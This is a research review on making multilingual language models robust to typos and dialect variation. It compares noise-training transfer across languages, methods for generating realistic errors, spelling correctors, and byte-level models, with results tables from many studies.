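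The transfer depended on the languages sharing an encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence. When each language had its own encoder, training on French character noise changed the scores on noisy German, Spanish and Italian by only −0.3 to +0.2 points.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues added character noise to English sentences only in the data for translation into French. The model then recovered about half of the performance it had lost to noise when translating English into German, Arabic and Japanese. All the errors were in English, so this shows that robustness carries over to other tasks in the same language more easily than to other languages.

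### No direct test with English typos since 2024

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no study that trained a model on English typos and reported separate results for typos in other languages. The recent multilingual tests by Zhao and colleagues and in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* compared models without training them on typos.

In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) gave models with up to 8 billion parameters further training on English web text with typos. The models learned to predict each correctly spelt word from the misspelt text before it, matching the predictions that the original model made from clean text. The researchers excluded misspelt words as targets so that the models wouldn't learn to write typos. Several of the models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, can process other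 languages, so the study had most of what it would need to test whether the training helps in those languages, but it tested them only in English.

### Preparing models for dialects

Researchers have tested transfer between languages much more thoroughly for dialects than for typos. Swiss German words can act like typos when given to a model trained on standard German. For example, German BERT's tokenizer splits the standard German "sonnig" ("sunny") into "sonn" and "ig", but it splits the Swiss German "sunnig" into "sun" and "nig".

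Aepli and Sennrich (2021) used this similarity in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*. They fine-tuned German BERT to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or article, with one random edit in 15% of the German words. Accuracy on Swiss German rose from 50.7% to 72.8%. When the task data had no noise, further pre-training on German text raised accuracy only to 52.1% with clean text and 53.9% with noisy text.

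The benefit depended on how closely the languages were related. With multilingual BERT, training with noise improved accuracy for all six closely related pairs, by 3.7 points on average. For example, training on Finnish with noise raised accuracy on Karelian from 72.4% to 79.2%. For the seven pairs of more distantly related languages, the average change was close to zero, but individual results ranged from a loss of 5.8 points (German to Old French) to a gain of 5.1 (French to Karelian).

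Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, used far more noise. They fine-tuned models to classify German requests to an assistant, using the clean requests and four copies with an edit in every word. The table shows accuracy on clean requests in other languages and dialects.

| Test language | German BERT, no noise | German BERT, noise | Multilingual BERT, no noise | Multilingual BERT, noise |
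|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss German | 74.9 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 85.7 |
| South Tyrolean | 59.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
| Dutch | 37.0 | 77.0 | 90.9 | 86.6 |
| Danish | 38.8 | 63.5 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| English | 78.0 | 77.5 | 91.3 | 86.1 |
| Italian | 21.3 | 44.4 | 73.3 | 62.5 |

Training with noise improved German BERT greatly in every language except English, even in Italian, which is not a Germanic language. Multilingual BERT had already learned Dutch, Danish, English and Italian in pre-training, and for these languages the noise did little good or some harm. Lower noise rates did less damage, but in English none gave better results than training without noise.

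Developers who train on English typos usually start from a multilingual model that was already trained on the target language. The large gains with German BERT show that noise can help a model process a language it wasn't trained on, but they don't show that noise helps with typos in a language it was trained on. The multilingual results also suggest that too much noise in one language can slightly weaken performance in the others.

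Noise did not help with some tasks in Srivastava and Chiang's tests. When models trained on Romanian sorted Moldavian news by topic, noise lowered their accuracy from 85.7% to between 80.0% and 84.9%. Noise made almost no difference when models trained on tweets from Spain judged the sentiment of Latin American tweets. Aepli and Sennrich, however, found a small gain of 1.4 points on the same Romanian and Moldavian news collection with multilingual BERT.

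To explain these differences, Srivastava and Chiang measured what share of the distinct tokens in the test data also occurred in the training data, and how long the others were. Romanian and Moldavian shared 97% of their tokens, so training with noise could help little. The Spanish varieties shared only 61 to 63%, and the new tokens averaged about six letters, long enough to be whole words with their own meanings. In Swiss German the new tokens averaged 4.4 letters. Random edits can prepare a model for spelling variants such as "sunnig", but not for a different word, such as "Wecker" where the model expects "Alarm".

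The gains can also be small when a model already handles a dialect well. Blaschke, Körner and Plank (2025), in *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?*, fine-tuned three models on a Norwegian translation of requests to an assistant and tested them mostly on Norwegian dialects. Adding noise to 10 to 30% of the words raised intent accuracy by at most 1.2 points, from a baseline of about 96%, and slot F1 by at most 1.3 points. They also trained models on the original English requests, but without added noise.

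### Why the benefit might carry over

Typo training could work as regularisation, keeping a model from depending too heavily on details of its training data. In English it seems to teach a model to rely somewhat on context, which should be useful in any language.

Aepli and Sennrich found good evidence that a model trained with noise learns to use context. In Swiss German, "d" is an article, but it is also a French word, and it occurred in their German training data only as a foreign word. The model trained on clean text tended to label it as foreign, while the model trained with noise was more likely to recognise it as an article from its position in the sentence, even though no typo in the training data had taught it to do so.

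In English, training on some types of error also helps a model with types it hasn't seen. Kojima and colleagues trained models on text with inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped letters, then tested them on those errors and on hyphens inside words, stray capitals and masked letters. On film reviews with errors in half the words, Llama 3 regained 57% of its lost accuracy for the error types it had trained on and 27% for the new ones. Training on English errors could therefore help with errors in another language too, though the benefit would probably be smaller still.

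Regularisation can improve transfer between languages without any misspelt text. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (2021) used adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which make a model tolerate small changes in its input. Both improved text classification in languages for which the model had no task data. Stickland and colleagues saw similar gains on clean text, and regularisation may be the main reason for them.

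Imitating the target language's own variation may also matter less than it seems. *DialUp!* (2025) introduced a method for preparing models for unseen dialects. Part of this method alters words according to how sounds typically change between a standard language and its dialects. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) compared these sound-based changes with random letter edits on nine tasks in German, Italian and Arabic dialects, and random edits did better on eight.

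Languages can also share word fragments. In the 2023 experiments, between 79% and 89% of the distinct tokens in the other languages' requests also occurred in the German training data, even though the tokenizer was made for German. An English typo that splits a word into short pieces therefore trains the model on pieces that also occur in misspelt German or Spanish.

### Script, tokenizers and input methods

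Shared fragments can't help much in Hindi or Arabic, whose letters, and therefore tokens, differ from those of English. Srivastava and Chiang limited their 2023 tests to languages in the same script as the training data. Transfer to another script would have to come mainly from the model relying more on context.

Noise may have little effect in some scripts even when it is in the right language. In a 2026 study, Srivastava and Chiang further pre-trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, in German, Italian and Arabic, using each language's own alphabet for the noise. They also trained a version on clean text, a comparison the XLM-R experiment lacked. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's representations of standard text and tested them on dialects.

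The table shows each language's average gain across three tasks. These averages are rough because the tasks use different measures. The last column shows how editing a quarter of the words changes the number of tokens per word.

| Language | Gain from clean text, points | Further gain from noise, points | Tokens per word, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.78 → 1.96 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.82 → 1.98 |
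| Arabic | 3.7 | −0.1 | 5.43 → 5.48 |

In Arabic, training on noisy text helped no more than training on extra clean text. Llama 2's tokenizer already cuts Arabic into pieces of little more than one letter, so a typo hardly changes how a word is split. Because the model already sees almost every word in fragments, training on typos can't teach it much about unusual ones. Arabic dialects also differ from the standard language in vocabulary and grammar, which letter edits don't imitate. The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, because noise changed the splitting of Italian and German words by similar amounts but helped much more in German.

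A newer tokenizer that keeps more Arabic words whole might make training with noise more useful, but the model would probably need it less. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2, which was trained on much more multilingual text. Training with noise still usually gave the best dialect scores, but for finding names in German and Arabic dialects, the model did best without further training.

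The conjecture is most plausible for errors made with input methods. When a Chinese typist picks the wrong entry from the menu, the text contains no unusual fragments, so a model can learn to repair the error only from context. No study has tested whether English typos teach a model to use context well enough to do this.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, training on French with whole words swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced recovered 44% of the performance lost to similar noise in Chinese and 47% in Japanese, compared with 14 to 23% in German, Spanish and Italian. The replacement words had similar meanings rather than similar sounds, so the experiments didn't test sound-alike errors. Still, for Chinese and Japanese, training on English errors like "there" for "their" may help more than training on misspellings like "thier".

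## How can realistic errors be produced for other languages?

Stickland and colleagues raised a model's average scores on misspelt text in several languages by training it on noisy English. In Pan and colleagues' translation experiments, however, training on noisy French helped far more with French than with other languages, so it is safer to train on errors typical of the target language. Researchers have obtained such errors mainly by collecting corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, simulating slips on the local keyboard, or measuring the errors in a small set of corrected texts and reproducing them in the same proportions.

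### Mining edit histories

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, and many edits correct a typo or misspelling. Many others change a fact or improve the wording, so a program has to filter them. Stickland and colleagues did this in five steps:

1. Split each version of an article into sentences and pair up sentences from consecutive versions.
2. Keep a pair only if both sentences have 2 to 120 tokens, they differ by fewer than five tokens, and the number of changed characters is at most 30% of the shorter sentence.
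3. Compare the two sentences and extract the words that changed.
4. Keep words that differ by only a character or two, and discard numbers and punctuation, since editors often correct dates.
5. For each correct word, count how often each wrong version occurs.

The result is an error dictionary. For example, the Spanish word "de" ("of") has the entries "del" (52%), "se" (32%), "do" (10%), "dë" (4%) and "en" (2%). "Del", "se" and "en" are common Spanish words, so at least 86% of these errors are real words, and many probably come from edits to grammar or wording rather than typos.

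To make a noisy sentence, the program picks words at random, looks them up and draws an error for each according to the recorded shares. It changes at most four words per sentence. Because it ignores context, it can produce errors that nobody would make there. In a French request for flights from Las Vegas to San Diego, for example, it replaced "San" with "Son" ("his").

### How realistic the mined errors looked

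The researchers asked language experts to imagine a hurried, careless or non-native user asking about flights in a chat. The experts first rated the realism of sentences with errors in 5, 10 or 20% of the words, without knowing the rates. The researchers kept the most realistic rate for each language and collected more ratings at that rate.

| Language | Error rate | Sentences rated realistic | Error pairs collected |
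|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20% | 94.5% | 330,000 |
| French | 10% | 95.4% | 270,000 |
| Spanish | 10% | 96.9% | 210,000 |
| Hindi | 5% | 95.4% | 40,000 |
| Japanese | 10% | 92.3% | 50,000 |
| Chinese | 10% | 86.2% | 10,000 |

Each percentage comes from about 75 sentences, so the German and Japanese results differ by fewer than two sentences. The researchers still kept German, which was slightly below their 95% threshold, and dropped Japanese. The Chinese result is worse than the others by a clearer margin.

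The ratings also depend on the text. On the longer passages of the inference test XNLI, experts rated 15% of the examples unrealistic when the error rate was 10%, and 27% when it was 20%. Some errors changed the right answer, so the researchers used a rate of 5% for XNLI. A "realistic" rating means only that a person might write such a sentence, not that people make these errors as often as the program does.

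Hindi yielded about an eighth as many error pairs as German, mainly because its Wikipedia is much smaller. For their pre-training experiments, the researchers took 13 million sentences from the German Wikipedia and only 100,000 from the Hindi one.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* describes a simpler method, with public code. Its program compares the words added and removed in each revision and keeps pairs that are one edit apart. Inspecting 320,000 pages yielded 15,000 German typos but only 3,300 Hindi ones. The distance measure normally counts swapping two letters as two edits, so the collection probably lacks typos like "freind".

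### Mining Japanese and Chinese

These filters don't work for Chinese and Japanese, where changing a single character often produces an unrelated word. Japanese also has no spaces between words, so a program can't run a spell checker directly on the old version of an article. Tanaka and colleagues used rules about individual characters and software that guesses how a text is pronounced. If two versions of a sentence contain different kanji but sound the same, the writer probably chose the wrong kanji conversion.

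Crowdworkers checked the resulting pairs. According to a 2021 follow-up by Tanaka and colleagues, the first version of the dataset left out swapped characters, and the check did not measure how many errors the method had missed.

For Chinese, Stickland and colleagues converted the words in each edit to pinyin without tone marks and kept pairs with the same pinyin. This finds words that sound alike but misses errors that come from entering the wrong pinyin. They also collected synonyms, leaving out nouns, verbs and adverbs to avoid large changes in meaning. This did not always work, and one of the requests that experts rated unrealistic begins with 然而 ("however"). They say they arrived at the Chinese and Japanese methods largely by trial and error.

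### Simulating the local keyboard

MulTypo, the generator that Zhao and colleagues built for their multilingual tests, needs no collection of errors. It uses a public database of keyboard layouts and works as follows:

1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate to get the number of typos.
2. Choose a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A nine-letter word is therefore three times as likely to get a typo as a one-letter word would be, though the program skips one-letter words.
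3. Choose a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between, because people seldom get the first letter wrong.
4. Choose an edit: insertion with a probability of 15.25%, or replacement, deletion or transposition with a probability of 28.25% each.
5. Make the edit. A replacement or an insertion uses the key immediately to the left or right in the same row. A transposition is allowed only if different hands type the two characters.
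6. If the edit is impossible or changes nothing, try another kind. Otherwise, halve the word's weight so that the typos spread out, and return to step 2.

One of the researchers' examples is a German puzzle about "der verbleibenden Teile" ("of the remaining pieces"), in which "verbleibenden" becomes "vervleibenden". If MulTypo puts one typo in these three words, the chance of this result is the product of four probabilities:

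- Word: the square roots of the lengths 3, 13 and 5 are 1.73, 3.61 and 2.24, so the chance of choosing "verbleibenden" is 3.61 ÷ 7.57, or 48%.
- Position: the first "b" is the fourth of 13 letters and has a weight of 0.118. All the weights add up to 1.8, so its chance is 6.6%.
- Edit: the chance of a replacement is 28.25%.
- Key: "b" has the neighbours "v" and "n", so the chance of "v" is 50%.

The result is about 0.4%, ignoring repeated attempts. In the same puzzle, MulTypo changed "der Teile" to "de rTeile", because it can also swap the last letter of a word with the space after it. Most English generators never produce this kind of typo.

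The rule about hands comes from ten-finger typing on an English QWERTY keyboard. The researchers applied the same left and right halves to every other layout without checking how people who use those layouts divide the keys. Many people also type with fewer than ten fingers. MulTypo covers only physical keyboards, but people make different errors on touchscreens, where autocorrection adds more. It also doesn't support Chinese, which would require simulating mistakes in typing pinyin and in choosing characters from the menu.

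### Did people find the typos natural?

At least 15 people per language each judged 30 sentences, 15 altered by MulTypo and 15 by a simpler program that made the same four edits without regard to the keyboard. The typo rates were 10, 40 and 70%. The table shows the average number of sentences, out of 15 from each program, that people judged natural.

| Language | MulTypo | Ignoring the keyboard |
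|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| English | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Hebrew | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Russian | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| French | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| German | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Bengali | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Georgian | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Greek | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Tamil | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 6.6 |

MulTypo did better in every language except Arabic, where the simpler program did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that their rules may not capture everything about typing in Arabic. Even in English, people found a third of MulTypo's sentences unnatural, partly because few people make typos in 40 or 70% of their words.

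The instructions may have favoured MulTypo because they described natural typos as mistakes people might make on a physical keyboard and gave neighbouring keys as an example. More than half of the participants for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian were non-native speakers with only basic knowledge of the language, so their judgements carry less weight.

The study's ratings show that MulTypo's typos look more natural. The study did not train any models on them, so it did not test whether they are better training data.

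### Measuring errors in corrected texts

Keyboard simulation leaves out dropped accents, wrong endings and most misspellings. A corrected text contains all of these, and a program can count them. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, built a generator called KaziText that takes its probabilities from collections in which people had corrected every error. It covers eight kinds of error:

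- missing accents
- wrong capitals
- wrong, missing, extra or swapped letters, and words that a spell checker would confuse
- wrong beginnings and endings of words
- punctuation
- spaces
- word order
- frequent confusions of words or phrases, which the program learns from each language's collection

KaziText estimates how common each kind of error is among a particular group of writers and how much the number of errors varies between sentences. Users can then raise or lower the overall rate. The collections contained about 24,000 sentences for German and 12,000 for Russian, mostly by learners. Czech had four collections, including essays by native schoolchildren and informal web discussions. The share of words with an error ranged from 5.8% in the schoolchildren's essays to 22.1% in the learners' writing, so a single error rate for Czech would suit neither group.

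Training on these errors helped with real ones. The researchers collected 2,223 Czech sentences that people had entered on a translation website, along with corrected versions and English translations. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | Original sentences | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Clean text and KaziText errors | 47.0 | 50.5 |

The training regained 3.7 of the 7.6 points lost to errors, or 49%, and lowered the score on corrected sentences by only 0.4 points. Karpukhin and colleagues regained 21% of the loss in Czech with random edits. However, their model was much smaller and they tested it on learners' errors inserted into TED talks, so the difference doesn't prove that KaziText's errors are better.

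Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types, because models got worse at a similar rate for different groups of writers as errors increased. The mix still mattered in some cases. For example, removing every accent from Czech text, as many people do online, lowered translation quality by about 10 BLEU points.

The researchers' model for analysing Czech grammar did best when its training data had about as many errors as the test data. This may explain why a 20% error rate in training worked well for Sengupta and colleagues, whose test requests had misspellings in 15% of their words. A lower rate may be better for users who make few errors.

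### Copying errors from 2,000 Russian texts

Martynov, Baushenko and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation*, needed much less corrected text. Their program aligns each misspelt sentence with its correction, letter by letter, and records the type and position of every error. For example, if someone wrote "здраствуйте" instead of "здравствуйте" ("hello"), it records a missing letter and its position. It then inserts errors into correct sentences at the same frequencies.

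The researchers measured the errors in about 2,000 Russian social media texts, multiplied the number of errors per sentence by ten, and used the resulting statistics to insert errors into 6.6 million correct texts. They trained spelling correction models on the pairs of corrupted and correct texts, then trained the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, further on a few thousand human corrections. On four Russian test sets, its F1 score was 19 to 24 points higher than that of the same model trained only on the human corrections.

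This gain doesn't show that the errors had to be realistic. The starting model was a translation system that had never learned to correct spelling, so 6.6 million examples of almost any kind of error might have helped a lot. The researchers did not train a model on random errors for comparison.

### Moving English statistics to another keyboard

For many languages, developers have no corrected texts. Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, started with English searches made in HubSpot's software products. They looked for pairs of similar queries that the same person had entered close together, where one query was at least 15 times as popular as the other. They found 195,000 pairs of typos and corrections among 94 million queries. From these pairs, they measured how common each type of edit was, where in the query it occurred, and which characters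 people typed in place of which others.

To make typos in another language, the researchers replaced each English character in the typo statistics with the character on the same key of the other keyboard. On a Russian keyboard, for instance, the keys for "a" and "s" produce "ф" and "ы". If 5% of the wrong letters typed for "a" were "s", then 5% of those typed for "ф" would be "ы". The researchers left the other statistics unchanged, assuming that these are much the same in every language, which they call "a bold assumption".

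The assumption is reasonable for typing slips but not for misspellings based on sound. English writers sometimes write "a" instead of "i" because the two can sound alike in an unstressed syllable, as in "definately". On a Russian keyboard, the keys for "i" and "a" produce "ш" (*sh*) and "ф" (*f*), which Russians have no reason to confuse. The method therefore turns some common English misspellings into Russian errors that hardly anyone would make.

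Models trained on these typos corrected 83% of Arabic test examples, 92% of Russian ones and 94% of Greek and Setswana ones. The researchers had no human typos in these four languages, so the test examples must have come from the same generator as the training data, and the results are weak evidence of how well the models would correct real errors. In English, where the researchers did have human errors, the same kind of model corrected between 18% and 66%, depending on the collection.

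The HubSpot figures also show how uncertain the basic proportions of typos are, even in English. The table compares them with figures from the eBay searches that Hasan and colleagues studied and with MulTypo's settings, which follow a 2012 study of keystroke records.

| Edit | HubSpot searches | eBay searches | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 39% | 43% | 28% |
| Insertion | 33% | 33% | 15% |
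| Deletion | 18% | 18% | 28% |
| Transposition | 11% | 6% | 28% |

MulTypo's true share of transpositions is lower, because it picks another edit when one hand types both letters. The remaining difference may come from how researchers collected the errors. Keystroke records include typos that people corrected straight away, while search records contain only those that people submitted.

### Are realistic errors better than random ones?

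Kuznetsov and Urdiales made the clearest comparison, in English. They trained identical spelling correctors on either typos drawn from their statistics or typos in which every edit, position and letter was equally likely. The table shows the share of human errors each corrected.

| Test errors | Realistic typos | Random typos |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot searches | 56.8% | 43.7% |
| Wikipedia's list of common misspellings | 65.9% | 63.6% |
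| Aspell | 40.3% | 37.7% |
| Birkbeck | 33.3% | 29.3% |

Realistic typos helped most with HubSpot searches, which the statistics came from. On the other collections, the advantage was only 2 to 4 points. The random typos were also worse than they needed to be, because half the letters available for insertions and replacements were capitals. Models trained on realistic typos were slightly more likely to change words that were already correct.

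Martynov and colleagues compared errors copied from human texts with errors from Augmentex, the rule-based Russian generator in their toolkit. They added each kind to the human corrections in the last stage of training. The table gives F1 scores for the largest model.

| Added errors | Social media | Mixed texts | Medical notes | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 62.4 | 74.9 | 44.9 |
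| Augmentex | 77.9 | 61.5 | 70.2 | 47.7 |
| Copied from human texts | 78.6 | 62.9 | 70.8 | 45.3 |

The copied errors did slightly better than Augmentex on three of the four test sets, but neither kind was clearly better than adding nothing. The model had already trained on millions of copied errors, so further copied errors could add little. Augmentex also uses statistics about which letters people confuse, so it is not a random baseline.

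In Sinhala, which about 20 million people in Sri Lanka speak, generic errors were less useful for training than language-specific ones. *LMSpell* (2025) started from an existing dataset whose errors follow the particular difficulties of Sinhala spelling, took 5,000 of its correct sentences, and introduced additions, substitutions and deletions at similar rates. Two multilingual models, mBART and mT5, corrected the original test set less well after training on these generic errors than after training on the language-specific ones. The language-specific errors had an advantage because the test errors resembled them, but a Sinhala writer's errors should resemble them too.

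All three comparisons used spelling correctors, which have to restore every letter of a word. A model that sorts requests or answers questions needs to recover only the rough meaning of a misspelt word, so realism may matter less for it. Random edits produced large gains in Karpukhin and colleagues' German experiment, which suggests that realism is not essential. Realism probably matters most for errors that random edits almost never produce, such as wrong conversions in Japanese.

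### Errors written by language models

Researchers have also asked language models to write errors. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) prompts a model to act as a schoolteacher, think about which grammar mistakes students might make in a sentence, add them, describe them and correct them. The researchers filtered out about 40% of the results. In their English data, 52% of the errors concerned verbs and 15% were missing words. To imitate typing on a phone, they then used ordinary rules to add typos with missing, repeated or swapped letters, or letters from neighbouring keys.

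Language models seem most useful for errors that depend on grammar or on the writer's first language. *RILEC* (2026) covers mistakes that Russian speakers make in English because of Russian. It generates them with a prompted language model, a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning, a dictionary of past errors, and rules for tenses and transliterated words. For Arabic, *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025) criticises one earlier generator for producing only spelling errors and another for not controlling the types and number of errors. Its method uses error labels to guide a model that writes the errors.

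A language model can consider the whole sentence, so it is less likely to produce an error like "Son Diego". But when asked for typical mistakes, it may overproduce the ones that textbooks discuss, so developers would still need human errors to check the proportions.

### What a new language needs

| Route | Data needed | Errors covered | Cost of adding a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit histories | A large Wikipedia | Typos, misspellings, accents and endings, mixed with changes of wording | Low for languages with spaces between words; new filters for Chinese and Japanese |
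| Keyboard simulation | A keyboard layout | Slips of the finger | Low: someone enters the layout and typing rules |
| Statistics from corrected texts | A few thousand corrected sentences or more | Most errors that the writers made, including accents, endings and spaces | Low if a collection exists, otherwise annotators must correct texts |
| English statistics on another keyboard | A keyboard layout and ordinary text | Single-character typos | Very low |
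| Language models | A model that writes the language well, and a filter | Mostly grammar so far | Computing time and checking |

Annotation need not be very expensive. Martynov and colleagues paid crowdworkers $1,171 to correct Russian texts for a training set and check the corrections. For a language like Hindi, a few thousand corrected sentences written by the intended users would show how often people drop vowel signs or separate joined letters, and a keyboard simulator could generate ordinary typing slips.

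Every method except mining also needs correct text to insert errors into, which can be hard to find in languages where people often omit accents. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) took sentences from the Romanian Wikipedia and discarded those with very few accented letters, because much Romanian text online, including some on Wikipedia, has none. This and other filters left 10 million sentences, but a smaller Wikipedia might not provide enough.

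## Can spelling correction or character-level models replace typo training?

Typo training works best with errors from the target language, which someone has to collect or imitate. Developers might avoid this work by correcting the text before the model processes it, or by using a model that reads characters or bytes instead of subword tokens.

### Google's spell checker in three languages

Belinkov and Bisk tested spelling correction with Google's tools from around 2018. They took the texts with natural errors from their translation experiments, accepted the spell checker's first suggestion for every mistake it found, and ran the corrected texts through Google Translate. The table gives BLEU scores.

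| Source language | Clean | With errors | After correction | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 18% |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 | 32% |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 | −8% |

The checker often had only one suggestion in French and German, but in Czech it often had a long list of forms of the same word. For "matke", it might offer "matka", "matce" and "matku", which all mean "mother" but have different roles in a sentence. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that choosing the right form would probably require a detailed model of the grammar.

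This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The Czech test also had more errors than the French one, and its errors came from learners rather than Wikipedia editors.

Google's tools have changed a lot since then, but any corrector still has to output one form. If it picks the wrong one, the next model receives a correctly spelt but wrong word and can't recover what the writer typed. Correction can work very well in English, where Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser protected BERT from adversarial typos far better than typo training did.

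### Language models as correctors

A large language model can correct spelling from a written instruction, without a list of errors or a keyboard map. Martynov and colleagues tested this in Russian, comparing the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with their own largest corrector and with Yandex.Speller, an existing Russian spell checker.

They report precision, the share of a corrector's changes that were right, and recall, the share of errors it fixed. From these we can calculate the number of unwanted changes per 100 errors. On social media posts, GPT-4 fixed 76 of every 100 errors with a precision of 57%, so it made about 133 changes, of which about 57 were unwanted.

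| Corrector | Social media: fixed / unwanted | Mixed texts: fixed / unwanted | Medical notes: fixed / unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 76 / 57 | 73 / 142 | 68 / 57 |
| Martynov and colleagues' corrector | 72 / 9 | 61 / 35 | 71 / 19 |
| Yandex.Speller | 60 / 12 | 51 / 46 | 48 / 12 |

GPT-4 fixed about as many errors as the specialised corrector, or more, but it also made many more unwanted changes. Not all of these would harm a later task. The annotators kept deliberate slang and dialect, so rewriting a colloquial phrase in standard Russian counts as unwanted even if the meaning stays the same. GPT-4's output also sometimes contained stock phrases that the researchers had to filter out.

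The OpenAI models did noticeably better in English than in Russian, which the researchers attribute to training data that was mostly English. Prompting a language model to correct typos removes the need for an English error model, but it still works better in English. These results are more than three years old, and current models are much stronger, so they may make far fewer unwanted changes. A strong model such as GPT-5.2, which lost very little accuracy at a realistic typo rate in English, may also have little need for a separate correction step. Correction by a large model therefore makes most sense when a smaller model performs the task.

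Specialised correctors depend on a model of a language's errors as much as typo training does. Martynov and colleagues trained theirs on millions of Russian texts with artificial errors. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023) needed a generator of Icelandic errors, and *Beqi* (2023), a corrector for the Senegalese language Wolof, used synthetic errors. A developer who has such a generator could use it to train the task model directly.

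### Reading letters and bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter or a common Chinese character takes three. A byte-level model has one vector for each of the 256 values, plus a few for special symbols, and works out the words in its later layers. Misspelling "nature" as "natuee" changes only one of its six bytes, but it makes BERT's tokenizer replace a single piece with three unrelated ones.

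Byte-level models also avoid a weakness of older character-based models, which have a fixed list of characters. Rosales Núñez and colleagues found that these older models could fail completely on a sentence containing an unlisted character, such as an emoji. On French social media comments, their character-based translation system scored 23.8 BLEU, while a subword transformer scored 27.5. A byte-level model has no unknown characters in any language because it reads every character, including emoji, as a sequence of bytes.

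The drawback of character-level models is that their inputs are longer. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) notes that an input of 128 subword tokens can become more than 1,000 bytes. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so an input eight times as long needs 64 times as many comparisons.

Two models handle the longer input differently. *CANINE* (2021) reads characters and merges neighbouring positions into a shorter sequence before the main part of the network, which makes it about as fast as BERT. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) accepts the longer input and changes little else about mT5, the multilingual subword model. The vocabulary takes up two-thirds of the parameters in the second-smallest mT5, while ByT5 has almost all of its parameters in its layers.

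### ByT5 under noise

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5 and mT5 models, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the English part of the inference benchmark XNLI, then tested both in all its languages. On clean text, ByT5 scored 79.7 and mT5 scored 81.1. The table shows how many points each model lost on noisy test text, first without and then with the same kind of noise in the English training data.

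| Noise in the test | mT5, clean training | ByT5, clean training | mT5, noisy training | ByT5, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters missing | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less in every case, although it still lost 11.4 points when letters were missing. This noise is severe, because a rate of 10% per character affects about four in ten five-letter words. None of it imitates keyboard errors or human misspellings.

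Robustness learned from English also appears to carry over to other languages. Training on English text with missing letters recovered 44% of mT5's loss and 28% of ByT5's. English is only one of XNLI's 15 languages, so most of the improvement must have come from the others. But the study reports only averages, and random deletions are the same operation in every language, so it can't show whether training on English keyboard typos would help other languages as much. Some kinds of noise may not help at all, since training on English text with random capitals increased mT5's loss.

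### CANINE's misleadingly small gap

Stickland and colleagues tested CANINE on misspelt requests to an assistant, again after fine-tuning on English only. On MultiATIS++, its average slot F1 fell from 37.95 to 35.61, while XLM-R's fell from 71.5 to 62.3. The scores for each language show that CANINE was not more robust, despite its smaller drop.

| Test language | XLM-R, clean | XLM-R, misspelt | CANINE, clean | CANINE, misspelt |
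|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0 | 82.2 | 92.2 | 78.5 |
| Average of German, Spanish, French and Hindi | 65.3 | 59.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 |

In English, both models lost almost 14 points. In the other languages, CANINE had hardly learned the task, so typos could not lower its score much. On MultiSNIPS, CANINE lost less in English, 1.5 points against XLM-R's 4.2, but it started from a lower score. Reading characters therefore didn't help the task transfer from English, and a model that labels clean Hindi badly is no use for misspelt Hindi either.

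### The fairest multilingual comparison

ByT5 and mT5 differ in more than their input, and so do CANINE and XLM-R. But the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained differ only in the tokenizer, and one of them uses ByT5's byte-level tokenizer. Native speakers prepared the noisy questions in five languages. The table shows the share of clean accuracy lost on these questions.

| Language | Keyboard errors: bytes | Keyboard errors: average of 14 models | Other typos: bytes | Other typos: average of 14 models |
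|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Italian | 22% | 18% | 18% | 23% |
| Turkish | 13% | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| Farsi | 26% | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chinese | 11% | 19% | Not tested | Not tested |

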